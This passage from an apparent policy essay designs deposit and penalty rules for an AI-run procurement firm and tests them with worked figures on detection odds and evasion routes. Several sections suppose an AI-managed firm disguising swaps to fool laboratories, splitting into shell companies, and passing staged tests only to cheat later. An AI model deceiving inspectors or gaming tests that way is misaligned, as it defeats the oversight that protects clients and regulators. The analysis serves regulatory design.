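If the firm swaps every order, the sample is certain to contain a swap. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the laboratory recognizes it and the tribunal upholds the finding. The stake must then be at least $10 million/0.5, or $20 million. Adding 25%, in case the regulator has underestimated the gain, brings it to $25 million.

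If a firm swaps only a few orders, the sample may miss them. The penalty is $1 million plus $48,000 for each swapped order, to discourage the firm from swapping more.

| Orders swapped | Gain | Chance of punishment | Amount forfeited | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 2.5% | $1.05 million | about $26,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | 20% | $1.48 million | about $299,000 |
| 50 | $1 million | 47% | $3.4 million | about $1.6 million |
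| 500 | $10 million | 50% | $25 million | $12.5 million |

At every scale the average loss exceeds the gain, and each further swap adds at least $24,000 to that loss. The schedule also limits the damage from mistakes, since an honest firm wrongly penalized over one order loses about $1 million.

If the firm's cost of capital is 12% and the deposit earns 4%, the deposit costs the firm $2 million a year. That is 1% of its sales, but a fifth of its fee if it keeps only 5% of sales.

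#### The finding and the money

The regulator picks the laboratory at random and pays it the same amount whatever the result. Missing records count as swaps, but late deliveries and price disputes don't.

A dishonest dealer might also deceive the firm. If the firm discovers the deception and reports it before learning which orders the laboratory will examine, it pays only the cost of correcting the orders. Without this exception, the deposit would give an honest firm a reason to hide the problem.

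If the firm swapped all 500 orders, the clients would receive $12 million and the treasury $13 million. Illinois, by contrast, puts the fines it collects into a fund belonging to the attorney general, the only official able to bring a case, so the office has a financial interest in winning.

### The assumption that matters most

The $20 million figure, before the margin, rests on several guesses. The table changes one at a time.

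| Assumption | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| As above | $20 million |
| The firm saves $30,000 per order instead of $20,000 | $30 million |
| Inspections take six months, and the bank doesn't limit open orders | $40 million |
| A disguise that fools one laboratory fools them all for two years | $90 million |
| The chance of recognizing and proving a swap is 10% | $100 million |

The answer depends most on whether inspectors can recognize and prove a swap. A regulator can estimate the gain from a swap fairly well by comparing the prices of new and reconditioned instruments, but could easily be wrong by a factor of five about the chance of proving one.

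The $90 million figure uses the same one-in-two chance of being caught as the first row. In the first row, the firm faces that chance afresh every quarter. The $90 million figure instead assumes that half of all disguises fool every laboratory, so a firm that gets through the first quarter can continue safely and gain $80 million over eight quarters. If its disguise fails, inspectors catch it in the first quarter, after it has gained $10 million. The average gain is $45 million, and the stake has to be twice that because the firm loses it only half the time.

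The regulator could measure part of this chance by secretly including reconditioned instruments among those the laboratory tests. If the laboratory missed most of them, improving the test would be better than demanding $100 million. But such a check would measure only how well the laboratory spots disguises the regulator has thought of.

### Ways around the rule

#### Splitting into many firms

An owner could register 50 companies with ten clients each. That would be expensive under this rule, because each company would need $1.48 million, for a total of $74 million. Splitting becomes attractive if legislators exempt small firms from the rule, as they often do.

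The best answer is to count companies under common control as one, for the exemption as well as the deposit. California and Illinois already do this when they measure a developer's revenue, and California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the self-driving rules, included companies under common control in its definition of a manufacturer. Illinois also makes a privately held developer name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. That disclosure wouldn't reveal an owner who had divided the shares among friends so that each held less than 5%, or show that one AI system was running 50 companies with different owners. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person, which could help if it also recorded which companies each agent managed.

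#### Moving abroad

The firm could register in a country without the rule and keep selling to the same clients, so the duty should depend on where the clients are. Illinois takes this approach to disclosure. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If the penalty for not posting a deposit were the same, a procurement firm would rather pay it than spend $2 million a year on the deposit.

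A stronger rule would bar the clients' banks from paying a procurement firm for an order without a number from the bank that holds the deposit. The regulator can reach both banks even when it cannot reach the firm. Some clients might still pay through a foreign account to save 1%. That matters less when they risk only their own money than when a faulty instrument could injure someone else.

#### Borrowing the stake

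Suppose the owner puts up $1 million and borrows the other $24 million from a lender who can recover it only from the deposit. If the firm swaps every order, the owner's average loss is $500,000, against a gain of $10 million. Insurance on the deposit, or a guarantee from a friendly investor, would have much the same effect.

At least $20 million therefore must be money the owner would lose. The owner could borrow it, provided the lender could recover the whole loan from the owner's other assets and an auditor checked each year that those assets existed. The rule would also ban insurance against forfeiture, much as American law bans sponsors of mortgage pools from hedging the risk they must keep. An owner with only $5.8 million could start with 100 clients.

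Secret side agreements would remain possible. They would be less dangerous if the lender watched the firm carefully, as a surety would, but a lender that trusted the firm's own reports would give little protection.

#### Harm that appears too late

The firm could fit cheap copies of a safety sensor that pass every test but fail after five years. By then the firm may have closed and recovered its deposit. Holding the full $25 million for ten years after closure instead of two would cost another $16 million, which few firms could afford.

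A cheaper option is for the owner to promise, before getting the deposit back, to repay up to $25 million if a swap comes to light within ten years. The promise is worth only what the owner still has when someone tries to collect. Investigators also need records that last as long as the promise. Illinois requires developers to keep audit reports for as long as a model is in use and five years afterward, and a similar rule would be reasonable here. An industry fund could compensate victims whom the owner couldn't pay, though it wouldn't deter the firm. None of these works well against serious harm that nobody can detect for many years, and a regulator would do better to approve the sensors before anyone installs them.

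### Licensing and testing first

An article in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterward, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe. It concludes that only licensing, independent testing and the power to stop a dangerous activity will work for the most advanced AI.

This is convincing for harms that would leave nobody able to collect, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a deposit can prevent harm it couldn't pay for, as in the earlier example of the skipped safety test.

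Licensing is difficult too, because the regulator has to know what to test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A test also shows only how a firm or model behaved when tested, and an AI-run firm that passed could change its model or instructions the next week.

The two approaches can be combined, and Common Dreams itself proposes a license that requires insurance and compensation funds. California's self-driving rules already combine them. Besides showing that it can pay $5 million, a company must test first with a safety driver in the car and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,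 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a detailed argument, with evidence, that its vehicles are safe. The department can limit a company's fleet or revoke its permit. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the department may do so over an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define.

A procurement firm could move through similar stages, with the deposit growing at each one.

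| Stage | Open orders allowed | Condition for entering | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, each approved by a person | The firm passes a test on simulated orders | $1.96 million |
| 2 | 100 | A laboratory examines every order from a year at stage 1 | $5.8 million |
| 3 | 500 | Two years of random inspections find no swaps | $25 million |

The early tests would mostly catch firms whose AI systems were incompetent or easily misled. The deposit would do more to restrain a firm that knew how to pass the tests and planned to cheat once it had 500 clients. California requires a new permit for certain changes to a self-driving service. Similarly, the procurement firm could be required to repeat the first test whenever it replaced the model that manages it.
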